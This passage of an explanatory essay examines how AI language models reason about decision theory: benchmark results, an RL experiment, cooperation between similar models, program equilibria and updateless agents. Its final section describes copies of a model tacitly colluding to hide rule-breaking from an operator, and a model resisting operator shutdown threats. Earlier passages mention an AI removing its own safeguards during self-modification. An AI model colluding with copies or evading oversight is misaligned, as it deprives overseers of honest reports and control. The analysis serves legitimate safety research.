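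Better reasoners may agree with EDT more often for reasons other than its being right. Among Anthropic's flagship models, agreement with EDT also has a correlation of 0.97 with release date, so anything that changed steadily from one Claude model to the next could be responsible. Newer models may have learned from more text by or about the LessWrong forum, where one-boxing is popular. Other companies may have trained their models on Claude's output, and more models may have trained alongside other agents.

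The developers tested a less interesting explanation, that all models lean towards EDT equally and the better ones are just better at working out which answer EDT gives. If so, a model's general ability shouldn't help predict its answer once we know whether it understood the particular problem. General ability still predicted the answer, which counts against this explanation but leaves the others open.

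### Whether the answers are really evidential

EDT and FDT usually give the same answer on this benchmark. It has very few questions like the smoking lesion problem, where the two theories differ most clearly, because many defenders of EDT deny that the theory tells people not to smoke. A few questions, such as those about Parfit's hitchhiker, counterfactual mugging and XOR blackmail, do separate EDT from updateless theories. The developers hope to add more.

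Anthropic therefore looked at how Mythos 5 reasoned. In 102 transcripts, the model worked out what FDT or a related theory would recommend. In 90 of them, it concluded that FDT agreed with EDT, and it chose their shared answer every time. In the other 12, it concluded that FDT agreed with CDT, and it chose that answer 10 times. Because EDT recommended the other choice in those 12 cases and CDT did in the 90, FDT fits the full set of choices better than either, although nobody checked whether the model had applied FDT correctly.

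One of the transcripts also shows why such answers are hard to interpret. Given the XOR blackmail problem, Mythos 5 explained that EDT pays and that FDT and CDT refuse, and it chose to refuse. But it also recognised the problem, named Yudkowsky and Soares's paper and noted which answer the paper defends, so it may have been giving the answer it thought was expected.

FDT explains Opus 4.7's answers less well. Excluding questions that also test something other than decision theory, the model didn't fully agree with EDT on 17 questions. If it were following FDT, EDT and FDT should differ on most of these, but according to one developer's classification, they agree on 13. On those 13, Opus 4.7 at least sometimes chose CDT's answer or made a mistake.

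The excluded questions show another weakness. In one, an AI assistant notices that a programmer's new agent will learn to behave more like a CDT agent than an EDT agent, and the question is whether the assistant must warn her. Opus 4.7 answered "no" all four times. The benchmark counts that as CDT's answer, but someone who prefers EDT might also think the assistant needn't warn her.

### What models say when the wording changes

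When asked which decision theory is correct, Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each chose FDT in all 100 attempts. Opus 4.7 denies endorsing EDT. One would expect a model that always names FDT to take one box.

Yet in another informal test, Fable took both boxes under the default wording but switched to one box when told to ignore what most philosophers think and consider its own position. Other capable models also changed many of their answers when given the same instruction. Fable may have treated the default question as a request for the expert view. Taking both boxes was the most popular answer in a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, at about 39%. The tests show that a model's answer to one prompt is a poor guide to its answer to another, but they don't prove that Fable contradicts itself, because the prompts differed.

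Changing the prize is also revealing. Early in 2026, seven leading models from different companies all said that they would take one box. When the questioner replaced the $1 million with $1,001, only the models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI switched to two. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, the expected payoffs are now:

- One-boxing: 0.99 × $1,001 = $990.99
- Two-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $2,001 = $1,010.01

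At that accuracy, EDT, FDT and CDT all recommend taking both boxes. EDT recommends one-boxing only if the predictor is right more than about 99.95% of the time. Grok 4 worked out roughly these two figures and still chose one box. That choice is defensible if the predictor is assumed to be perfect, since $1,001 is more than $1,000, but Grok's calculation assumed an imperfect one. Its answer looks more like a general preference for one-boxing than an application of any of the theories.

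### How training can reward defection

Developers shape a model's choices partly through reinforcement learning, which grades the model's attempts at tasks and makes it more likely to repeat whatever earned a high grade. Anthropic mentions an argument that this favours CDT, because many training methods reinforce the acts that *cause* a higher grade. In 2026, researchers tested the idea by having Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, play prisoner's dilemmas against a copy of itself.

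In the basic version, each player gets 1 point if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 2 and the other loses 1. The researchers ran the model 16 times on each prompt and graded each run by its average score against the other 15. Suppose *m* of those 15 cooperate.

- Grade for cooperating: [*m* × 1 + (15 − *m*) × (−1)] ÷ 15 = 2*m*/15 − 1
- Grade for defecting: [*m* × 2 + (15 − *m*) × 0] ÷ 15 = 2*m*/15

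Defecting earns one point more, whatever *m* is. The training method compares each run's score with the average for its group of 16, and makes the model more likely to repeat runs that score above the average and less likely to repeat runs that score below it.

| Runs that cooperate | Grade of each cooperating run | Grade of each defecting run | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 of 16 | 0.87 | 2.00 | 0.94 |
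| 12 of 16 | 0.47 | 1.60 | 0.75 |
| 8 of 16 | −0.07 | 1.07 | 0.50 |
| 4 of 16 | −0.60 | 0.53 | 0.25 |

Whenever a group contains both kinds of run, defectors get above-average grades and cooperators get below-average ones, so training reinforces defection until no run cooperates. As cooperation disappears, the average grade falls from 1 point when every run cooperates to 0 when none does (last column). A developer who compared whole versions of the model and kept the one whose copies scored best against each other would choose the cooperative version.

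The method uses the two-boxer's reasoning as a training rule. It calculates how much better a run would have done by acting differently, with the other runs held fixed. It gives the run no credit for being evidence of what the other runs will do.

In some of the 32 training prompts, a lone defector got 10 points instead of 2. This increases the incentive to defect but makes the results harder to interpret. Copies of a language model have the same probability of cooperating, but each samples its answer separately, so they sometimes choose differently. If both cooperate with probability *q*, each gets 9*q* − 8*q*² points on average. This average peaks at about 2.5 points when *q* is 9/16, compared with 1 point if they always cooperate. So even an agent that takes the correlation with its copy into account should sometimes defect in these prompts.

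### What Kimi learned

The training changed Kimi's answers about decision theory as well as its play. Across 1,000 attempts, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to name CDT as the correct theory after training. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 answers changed from agreeing with EDT to agreeing with CDT, and 2 changed the other way. The net shift of 22 answers equals about 32% of the questions on which Kimi had originally agreed with EDT alone.

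Kimi's written reasoning changed too. In one prompt, two market sellers had to choose between holding their prices and slashing them. At the start of training, Kimi worked through the dominance argument for slashing, but then decided that an identical copy would reach the same conclusion, and held its price. After 70 rounds of training, it still noted that the other seller was an identical copy, but treated the dominance argument as decisive and slashed its price.

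The new opinions depended heavily on how the question was worded. Before training, Kimi never agreed that cooperating in a twin prisoner's dilemma was irrational, but afterwards it agreed in 18 of 20 attempts. When asked whether *LessWrong* recommends irrational behaviour in the same dilemma, however, it answered "no" all 20 times, both before and after training. Mentioning the forum seems to have been enough to bring back the argument for cooperating.

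This is good evidence that training on behaviour can change a model's stated theory, but much weaker evidence about how developers' usual training affects models. The researchers chose a simple set-up in which the effect would be easy to find, and developers are unlikely to train models on many games against copies, graded in this way. If ordinary reinforcement learning pushed strongly towards CDT, we might expect newer models to give more of CDT's answers on DTBench, but they give fewer. Other parts of training may outweigh such a push, or it may change how models act in games without changing the opinions they give about those games.

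### Learning from a predictor's rewards

In 2021, James Bell and colleagues had already predicted on theoretical grounds that some learning agents would have trouble in environments that respond to the agent's policy, as Newcomb's predictor does. They studied *value-based* reinforcement learning, in which an agent estimates how much reward each act brings and increasingly chooses the act with the higher estimate.

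Suppose the visible box holds $1, the opaque box can hold $10, and the predictor forecasts one-boxing exactly as often as the agent one-boxes. If the agent one-boxes half the time, the opaque box is full half the time. One-boxing then earns $5 on average and two-boxing earns $6, so the agent shifts towards two-boxing. The opaque box is then full less often, but two-boxing still earns $1 more, so the agent keeps shifting. It ends up taking both boxes for $1, although it could have earned $10 by always taking only the opaque box.

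Bell and colleagues proved that such an agent can settle only on a ratifiable policy, one whose acts still look best to an agent that follows it. In some problems the agent never settles. Their result applies to a particular family of learning methods. The method that trained Kimi works differently, but it also rewards an act for doing better against a prediction or opponent that the method treats as fixed.

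*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent that avoids this trap by comparing whole policies. *Infra-Bayesianism* is a theory for agents that can't assign a probability to every possibility. The agent keeps a set of hypotheses, works out how each policy would do under the hypothesis least favourable to it, and picks the policy with the best worst case.

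They tested it on the same $1 and $10 boxes with a predictor that reads the agent's policy. If the predictor's accuracy is *α*, always one-boxing earns $10 × *α* on average and always two-boxing earns $1 + $10 × (1 − *α*). One-boxing is better once *α* is above 0.55, and the agent switched to one-boxing at that point. At 90% accuracy, it one-boxed and earned $9 on average, while two-boxing would have earned $2.

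The result is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers gave the agent all the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance, so it had nothing to learn. The worst-case rule also had no effect, since there was only one hypothesis. The agent took one box because the researchers had it choose a policy and told it how the prediction depended on that policy. An updateless agent would also take one box.

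The worst-case rule mattered in a separate test without a predictor. The infra-Bayesian agent chose repeatedly between two options, and in some versions of the game the better-paying option was a trap that occasionally caused a huge loss. When traps were common, the agent did far better than an ordinary Bayesian agent that had started out almost sure there were none. When traps were rare, its median shortfall from the best possible policy was 39.6 points, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with accurate beliefs. Aryal and colleagues have so far built the agent only for small problems with a limited number of outcomes.

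### Cooperation between similar models

Two AI agents that meet in practice will seldom be exact copies, since they may run on different models, or on the same model with different instructions. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) therefore told nine models how similar they were to the other player, from 0% to 100%, before a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. They tested each model ten times at each similarity level.

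When nobody mentioned similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. With a similarity score, the models fell into several groups:

- Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%. They reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%.
- GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level.
- Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80%, in seven runs out of ten, and then less, falling to zero at higher scores.
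- GPT-4o chose unpredictably throughout, with cooperation rising only slowly.

The Claude result is a reason not to infer a model's behaviour from its DTBench answers. More capable Claude models increasingly say that people should one-box or cooperate with copies, but this smaller one defected when the similarity was greatest. Kimi K2.6, by contrast, cooperated fully with a partner that the prompt described as completely similar, although training on the twin games made the same model favour defection.

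The models' written reasoning suggests that most cooperated out of self-interest. They nearly always discussed their own payoff and rarely mentioned the players' combined payoff. As the score rose, they wrote more often that similar reasoners would reach the same decision. GPT 5.4 mini tended to treat the other player as a separate agent it couldn't influence, which is CDT's reasoning.

Models can interpret the same similarity score in different ways. In the Kimi experiment's basic payoffs, a player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives the other player 2. Suppose a score of *X* means that the other player makes the same choice with probability *X*. If the other player defects the rest of the time, cooperating is worth 2*X* − 1 on average and defecting is worth 0, so cooperating is better when *X* is above 50%. If the other player makes the *opposite* choice the rest of the time, defecting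 is worth 2 − 2*X*, and cooperating is better only when *X* is above 75%. Models used both assumptions, though the first was more common. Two models that both follow EDT could therefore choose differently when given the same score of 60%.

Kundu and colleagues turn this reasoning into a kind of equilibrium. All players follow the same strategy, and none expects to gain by changing it, assuming that each of the others would make the same change with probability *b*. When *b* is 0, nobody else would change, so the result is an ordinary Nash equilibrium, and in the prisoner's dilemma everyone defects. When *b* is 1, the players are exact copies and must use whichever shared strategy is best for all of them. With the payoffs above, mutual defection is stable when *b* is below one half, and mutual cooperation is stable when it is above.

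Cooperation by similarity is harder to guarantee in larger groups. With *n* players, each player's payoff in an equilibrium can fall below what the best shared strategy would give them by up to 1 − *b*ⁿ⁻¹ of the range between their best and worst payoffs. If *b* is 90%, that limit is 10% of the range for two players and 34% for five. The models also cooperated less in a game with more than two players.

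Kundu and colleagues computed the similarity score from models' answers to benchmarks on subjects as different as science and moral dilemmas, and the choice of subject made little difference to how much the models cooperated. Gemini and Claude even responded to scores that were random noise. Gemini, Grok and Qwen sometimes cooperated when told that a score existed but not what it was. But models cooperated less, some of them much less, when the prompt described the same measure as a difference instead of a similarity.

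In another version, the models read each other's answers and reasoning and judged for themselves how similar they were. They cooperated more consistently, but tended to rate almost any partner as highly similar. If the partner only writes in a similar way and can still defect, a model that cooperates because of that rating loses a point and gives the partner two.

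## Whether designers of AI agents need a new decision theory

Philosophers can leave Newcomb's problem unsettled, but a program that meets a predictor will make some choice, and its developers can influence which one. Some researchers conclude that developers need a better theory than CDT or EDT before they build very capable agents. Others think existing tools are enough, or that a theory of rational choice would help little with the kind of AI companies now build.

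### Why software might need one

People rarely meet anyone who can predict them with 99% accuracy, but someone who has a copy of a program can predict it that well by running the copy first. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) lists access to each other's source code as one way AI agents may differ from human players.

Suppose two companies' agents have $100 to divide. One proposes a split, and if the other rejects it, neither gets anything. The proposer has a copy of the responder and tests offers on it beforehand. A responder that follows CDT accepts any positive amount, because rejecting an offer it has already received only loses money. The proposer discovers this and offers $1. A responder that follows EDT would also accept the dollar. A responder that would reject anything below $50 gets $50, and an updateless agent can adopt such a policy.

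*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport 2025) points out that agents that follow either standard theory also can't credibly threaten to punish a broken contract if the punishment would leave them worse off. A flawed decision rule can also lose an agent money. For example, the CDT agent that buys a $1 box from a seller who can predict its choice would be an easy target for anyone who had its code.

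Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the non-profit where Yudkowsky and Soares developed FDT, had a broader reason for studying these cases than to keep an AI from losing money in Newcomb's problem. They argued that if the best available theories recommend bad choices whenever someone copies or predicts the agent, then nobody yet understands what good decision-making is. Without that understanding, engineers will find it hard to tell whether a powerful system is reasoning well, or to predict what it will do.

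MIRI researchers have compared this work to Claude Shannon's 1950 account of how a computer could play chess. A program that searched every line of play to the end would be far too slow to run, but it gave later programmers an ideal to approximate. Soares and Fallenstein argued in 2015 that neither CDT nor EDT could serve as such an ideal for artificial agents.

This is a reasonable case for research, but it doesn't show that a designer must adopt any particular replacement. Companies have built very capable language models without an agreed theory of good reasoning, so the argument depends on whether making AI safe requires more understanding than making it capable did. That is plausible but hard to establish in advance.

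### Agents that must trust their successors

An AI system that edits its own code or helps to train its replacement could remove a safeguard that gets in its way. In *Seeking Collaborators*, Abram Demski, who defended updateless choice against the Bomb case, argues that developers should want safeguards that preserve themselves even if they don't plan to let the system modify itself.

Demski and colleagues say that a set of properties *tiles* if an agent with those properties has no motive to change them over time. An agent trusts its later self or a successor if it wouldn't modify that agent given the chance. CDT fails this test in Newcomb's problem because, before the prediction is made, a CDT agent would pay to become a one-boxer. Any argument that a safeguard will last has to assume that other features of the agent will last too, so the argument is weak if the agent wants to replace its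 own way of making decisions.

Demski and colleagues prove that, under strong assumptions, updateless agents do better. In their simplest theorem, an agent chooses a complete policy in advance, and for every policy that involves self-modification, another produces the same outward behaviour without it. If the agent's success depends only on outward behaviour, it can't do better by modifying itself.

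The proof is short because the agent decides everything in one enormous calculation, so it never has to trust a later decision. Real agents can't plan that far ahead, so they have to trust successors whose choices they can't foresee, just as a weak chess player can trust a grandmaster without knowing the grandmaster's next move.

A more realistic agent chooses one response at a time, like Dai's first version of UDT, and so can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it presses a red or a green button, loses its memory, is told that this is its second turn, and presses a button again. It gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice and nothing otherwise. If *r* is the probability that its other self presses red, pressing red is worth $5 × *r* and pressing green is worth $10 × (1 − *r*). An agent that puts *r* above two thirds presses red, and would do better to rewrite itself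 as an agent that chooses whole policies.

To prove that the one-response agent trusts itself, Demski and colleagues have to assume that it never falls into traps like this. They call that a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" and then look for weaker ones. Their theorems are mathematical sketches, and they accept that such results are far from practical advice.

But the underlying concern has become more practical. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), an October survey, notes that a system that revises its own improvement process can relax its standards for accepting later changes. It is still an open question how to keep goals and safeguards in place over many revisions.

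Demski's own recent work suggests that research on trust can make progress before there is a new decision theory. *What comes with cheap math* describes a project from mid-2026 on when humans can justifiably trust an AI and its later improvements. The project models them as *logical inductors*, algorithms that learn to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical claims they haven't yet proved. Demski calls the set-up naive about decision theory, since it takes both boxes and ignores updateless choice, and these simplifications may turn out to matter.

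### What a causal agent would turn itself into

Two-boxers and one-boxers often agree about which agent to build, even when they disagree about which act is rational. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, thinks the two camps are mostly answering different questions. He thinks most causal decision theorists would accept that, if they could, they should stop doing what they consider right and become the kind of agent that does well. He also thinks updateless theories are clearly better than CDT or EDT for building AI.

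Some people who favour CDT similarly treat it as a *criterion* for judging whether an act is rational, not as a *procedure* that an agent should run.

Rob Bensinger of MIRI objects to separating the questions so sharply. He argues that the rules of good choice should be the same for brains and computers, just as the rules of arithmetic are the same for people and calculators. He may be right, but an engineer who has already decided to build a one-boxing agent doesn't need to know whether one-boxing is rational or only useful.

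The agreement has a limit, which becomes clear if a CDT agent rewrites its own code. Suppose that at 7 a.m. such an agent learns that it can do this. In the afternoon it will play Newcomb's game twice, once against each of two predictors who are right 99% of the time. One will scan its new code at 9 a.m. The other scanned its old code yesterday, predicted what the agent would become, and decided on that basis whether to fill the opaque box.

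| Rule for the afternoon | Predictor who scans at 9 a.m. | Predictor who scanned yesterday, if the chance of a full box is *q* |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $990,000 | *q* × $1,000,000 |
| Take both boxes | $11,000 | *q* × $1,000,000 + $1,000 |

The new code will influence the 9 a.m. prediction, but it can't influence yesterday's. The agent therefore writes a successor that takes one box from predictors who examined it after 7 a.m. and both boxes from those who made their forecasts earlier. People call this successor *son of CDT*. It averages $990,000 in the first game and $11,000 in the second, for a total of $1,001,000. An agent that took one box both times would average $1,980,000.

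Arbital's *Son of CDT* says the moment of rewriting has a "magical significance" for the new agent. Any further agents that son of CDT builds keep that moment as their cut-off. One comment on *Can you control the past* concludes that a CDT agent can never fully repair itself, because it still ignores correlations from before the change. A two-boxer will answer that nothing needs repair, since yesterday's predictor has already filled the box or left it empty by 7 a.m.

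Soares and Fallenstein gave a more worrying example. A researcher has a copy of an agent's original code and can release a virus that would cost each of them $150 million. The agent can stop the virus by paying the researcher $100 million. The researcher will release it only if confident that the agent will pay, and the agent can rewrite itself before the researcher decides.

A CDT agent reasons that the researcher's forecast depends on the old code, which it can no longer change. If the researcher releases the virus, paying saves $50 million, so the agent has no reason to modify itself to refuse. The researcher foresees this, releases the virus and collects the money.

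A human developer is in a better position than either of these agents, because the developer can choose the agent's behaviour before anyone has a copy of its code. A developer who follows CDT can therefore build an agent that deals well with every predictor whose forecast depends on the finished program, which should include most of the predictors the agent meets.

CDT and EDT developers can disagree about what to build when their choices are correlated with those of other developers. Suppose two companies start from the same open-weight model and prepare agents that will play a single prisoner's dilemma, in which neither agent can inspect the other. A CDT developer treats the other company's choice as causally independent of its own and builds an agent that defects. An EDT developer who expects the other company to reason the same way may build one that cooperates. The disagreement matters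 less if the agents can read each other's code.

Developers can also change an agent's preferences instead of its decision theory. Hadfield and Koh note that people who delegate bargaining often prefer a representative who is less desperate to agree, and that developers can in principle choose an AI agent's preferences quite freely. A responder with a strong enough preference against unfair offers will reject $1 out of $100 while following CDT. But if both companies build agents that accept no less than $60, neither company gets anything. Hadfield and Koh warn of this kind of race to the bottom, which a new decision theory wouldn't automatically prevent.

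### Programs that read each other's code

Game theorists have studied agents with readable code since the 1980s. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz defined a *program equilibrium*, in which players submit programs that can read each other's code, and no player can do better by submitting a different program. The mathematician Andrew Critch illustrates the idea in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) with a prisoner's dilemma in which a player who defects gains 1 point and the other player loses 2.

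| | Other program cooperates | Other program defects |
|---|---|---|
| Program cooperates | 2 | 0 |
| Program defects | 3 | 1 |

Suppose both players submit a program called CliqueBot, which cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Both programs cooperate, and each player gets 2 points. If either player submits a different program instead, the other's CliqueBot defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1 point. Neither player can gain by changing programs, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium even though they play the game only once.

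The players can reach this result while following CDT, because the program one player submits causally affects what the other program does. CliqueBot itself isn't a CDT agent. It cooperates even when defecting would earn 3 points, because it is programmed to do so. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) likewise analyses cooperation from the agent designers' point of view, so it need not settle whether cooperating with a copy is rational.

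A weakness of CliqueBot is that two versions defect against each other if they differ only by a comment, which doesn't change how the program runs.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) avoids this problem by using proofs. A program called FairBot looks for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. It might seem that two FairBots would wait for each other forever, but they cooperate because of Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. According to the theorem, if a formal system can prove that *a proof of P would make P true*, then it can prove P. The argument has three steps:

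1. Let P be the claim that both FairBots cooperate. If there were a proof of P, each program would find a proof that the other cooperates, so both would cooperate and P would be true.
2. The formal system can prove everything in step 1, because it follows from the programs' code.
3. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove P. Each FairBot finds the proof and cooperates.

FairBot can cooperate with a program whose code differs from its own, and it never cooperates with one that defects against it, as long as its logic proves only true statements. Critch extended the result to programs that can search only for proofs up to a certain length. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) adds that different kinds of proof-based programs also cooperate with each other.

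Proofs work less well for modern AI. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) note in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about what a large neural network will do, so they study programs that run each other instead. In Oesterheld's earlier version, the program cooperates outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise it simulates the other program and copies what that program did in the simulation.

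If two such programs meet, each simulation may start another, but eventually one cooperates outright and the rest copy it. With ε at 10%, this takes nine simulations on average. A program that always defected against this one would average 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.2 points, compared with 2 if it always cooperated. More generally, a program that cooperates with probability *q* averages 1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)*q* points, so always cooperating is best whenever ε is below one half.

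This design fails with three players. Each program then simulates two others, so with ε at 10% every run starts 1.8 further runs on average, and they may never stop. Even if the runs stop, the programs may be unable to determine whom to punish. A simulated player that defects may be cheating, or punishing a third player that cheated in a simulation the simulated player ran.

Cooper and colleagues solve both problems by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers. The sequence determines how many rounds of simulation there will be, and each program can see what all the programs did in earlier rounds. These programs can then sustain any achievable outcome that gives each player more than the others could force it down to. Programs that rely on simulation can't sustain everything that Tennenholtz's original method can unless they share random numbers.

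These results weaken the case for a new decision theory, because designers who follow CDT can already build agents that cooperate when they can read each other's code. But a game can have more than one program equilibrium, and designers still need a way to choose which to aim for. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, since neither player can gain by replacing only their own. Each side also needs some assurance that the code it has read is the code that will run.

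### Problems that updateless theories haven't solved

A designer convinced that CDT and EDT are inadequate has no finished theory to replace them. Wei Dai, who proposed UDT, now doubts that it is on the right track but regards it as a promising direction to explore. Dai has listed seven major problems.

Some of these problems have come up already. For example, UDT can't represent self-interest, and there is no account of what would follow if an algorithm's output were different. People can't read their own source code, so it is unclear how they should work out which other agents decide as they do. UDT also treats different views about self-locating uncertainty as different preferences, and Dai isn't sure that this is right or where the preferences would come from.

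Mixed populations pose another problem. Suppose 90% of agents are updateless, 10% follow CDT, and nobody can tell them apart. They meet at random to play the prisoner's dilemma above.

- Updateless agents cooperate: 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.8
- CDT agents defect: 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8

The updateless agents are right to cooperate by their own standard, because they would get only 1 point each if they all defected. But the CDT agents get more points than they do. A developer who adds one more agent to this population will earn the most by adding a CDT agent, as long as other developers don't do the same. If many do, and the updateless agents fall below half the population, cooperating is no longer worthwhile for them and everyone gets 1 point.

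Dai also finds that games between updateless agents are generally more confusing than games between CDT agents. In bargaining, for example, the responder who held out for $50 would do better with a policy of rejecting anything below $99, if the proposer always gives way to a firm policy. But the proposer can reason the same way and adopt a policy of never offering more than $1, whatever it learns about the responder. If both adopt these policies, they get nothing.

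Each side gains by committing before the other does, so each has a reason to commit hastily. Among agents that predict each other, the advantage may go to the one that commits first in its *reasoning*, even if it acts later. An agent might avoid thinking about its opponent, in case it discovers a commitment that it would have to give way to. Researchers call this a commitment race, and nobody has a reliable way to prevent one.

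Greater intelligence may not help agents coordinate. *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* argues that smarter agents will find better ways to coordinate but also better ways to trick each other into giving up a larger share. We would need some further reason to expect the first effect to outweigh the second.

UDT also needs a starting set of probabilities, and it isn't obvious which ones to use. If the agent starts with too little information, it may act on possibilities it has since ruled out. If it starts with too much, it loses the advantages of being updateless. A real program may not have a single set of starting beliefs. LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness* notes that UDT in some senses doesn't learn, and describes a compromise in which the agent revises some of its original probabilities without fully updating on its evidence.

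Researchers at MIRI disagree about these matters. In the *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, Scott Garrabrant leans towards thinking that an updateless version of EDT is correct for an ideal reasoner, but warns that an agent that pretends to be ideal can cause a catastrophe. Demski thinks it is reasonable to believe that updateless choice is doomed and that agents must find another way to get its benefits.

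Dai is unsure whether a person should pay Omega after losing the coin toss, but is more confident that we should build AIs that would pay. So Dai too thinks that we may be able to choose an agent's behaviour before settling what is rational. However, the unsolved problems make it risky to turn that choice into a rule for every case.

### Which attitudes to train

Even a finished theory would be difficult to install in a current AI agent. A classical program might contain a line that calculates expected utility, in which its programmer could replace P(S) with P(S | A), but a language model has no such line. As Hadfield and Koh explain, developers train a network with hundreds of billions of parameters and then adjust it by rewarding some outputs over others. They can't be sure what the resulting model is optimising, let alone which formula it uses.

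Some philosophers suggest using decision theory more modestly, as a source of simple conditions that training might instil. For example, a developer could train an agent to choose X over Z if it reliably chooses X over Y and Y over Z. A few such conditions are probably easier to teach than a complete theory, and together they can have surprisingly strong consequences.

Developers can currently influence a model's attitudes, such as how it treats its copies, what it does when it thinks someone has predicted it, and whether it gives in to threats. The experiment with Kimi suggests they may do so without meaning to.

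Treating copies' choices as linked to one's own can be useful. Suppose 100 copies of an assistant work for different customers and share a server. An extra request saves a copy's own customer one minute but delays each of the other 99 by three seconds. A copy that considers only what its own request causes for its own customer will send it. If they all do, every customer gains one minute and loses almost five. Copies that each choose as if deciding for all of them won't send the extra requests, and they don't need to communicate to agree on this.

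The same attitude can work against the people who run the system. Suppose an operator asks two copies of a model to each report any rule-breaking by the other, and rewards reports. Both have broken a rule and would rather hide it. Their payoffs might then be the same as in the prisoner's dilemma above, but here the operator wants them to defect by reporting each other, not cooperate by staying silent.

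A copy that follows CDT reports, because reporting gains it 1 point whatever the other copy does. A copy that follows EDT stays silent if the chance that the other copy makes the same choice is above 75%. The threshold is the same in the Kimi experiment, which had equivalent payoffs.

Two copies of the same model could easily exceed that threshold, and they could conceal the problem without exchanging a message that the operator might intercept. Anthropic had this kind of cooperation in mind when it decided to measure its models' leanings with DTBench. Garrabrant suggests, partly as a joke, that people might prefer tools that aren't updateless and don't identify with their algorithm, to keep control of them.

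Training models to reason causally would not fully prevent collusion, because CDT agents can also collude if they meet repeatedly or can read each other's code, as FairBot shows. An operator can reduce the risk by using a different model as the reviewer. If the chance of a matching choice falls to 60%, even an EDT agent reports. But that depends on how similar the models believe they are, and the models that Kundu and colleagues tested tended to rate almost any partner as highly similar.

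The copies in this example also collude only because they want to hide something. If a model wants its operator to know about rule-breaking, it will report it under any of these theories. Developers who can reliably train this honesty therefore need to worry less about how a model reasons about its copies. The choice of decision theory matters more if the model may have the wrong goals.

Attitudes to threats involve a similar trade-off. An agent that refuses all extortion negotiates well in a market where other agents can predict it. But an operator who says that a model will be shut down if it breaks a rule is also announcing an unwelcome consequence to change its behaviour. A developer would want the model to resist extortion but accept the operator's authority, and a model disposed never to give way would resist both.

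Developers could try to train different attitudes for different situations, so that copies cooperate on the work their operators assign but report on each other when asked. It isn't clear how well training can keep these attitudes separate. A few simple games were enough to change Kimi's stated opinions about decision theory in general, so training meant for reviewers might also make a model worse at sharing a server.
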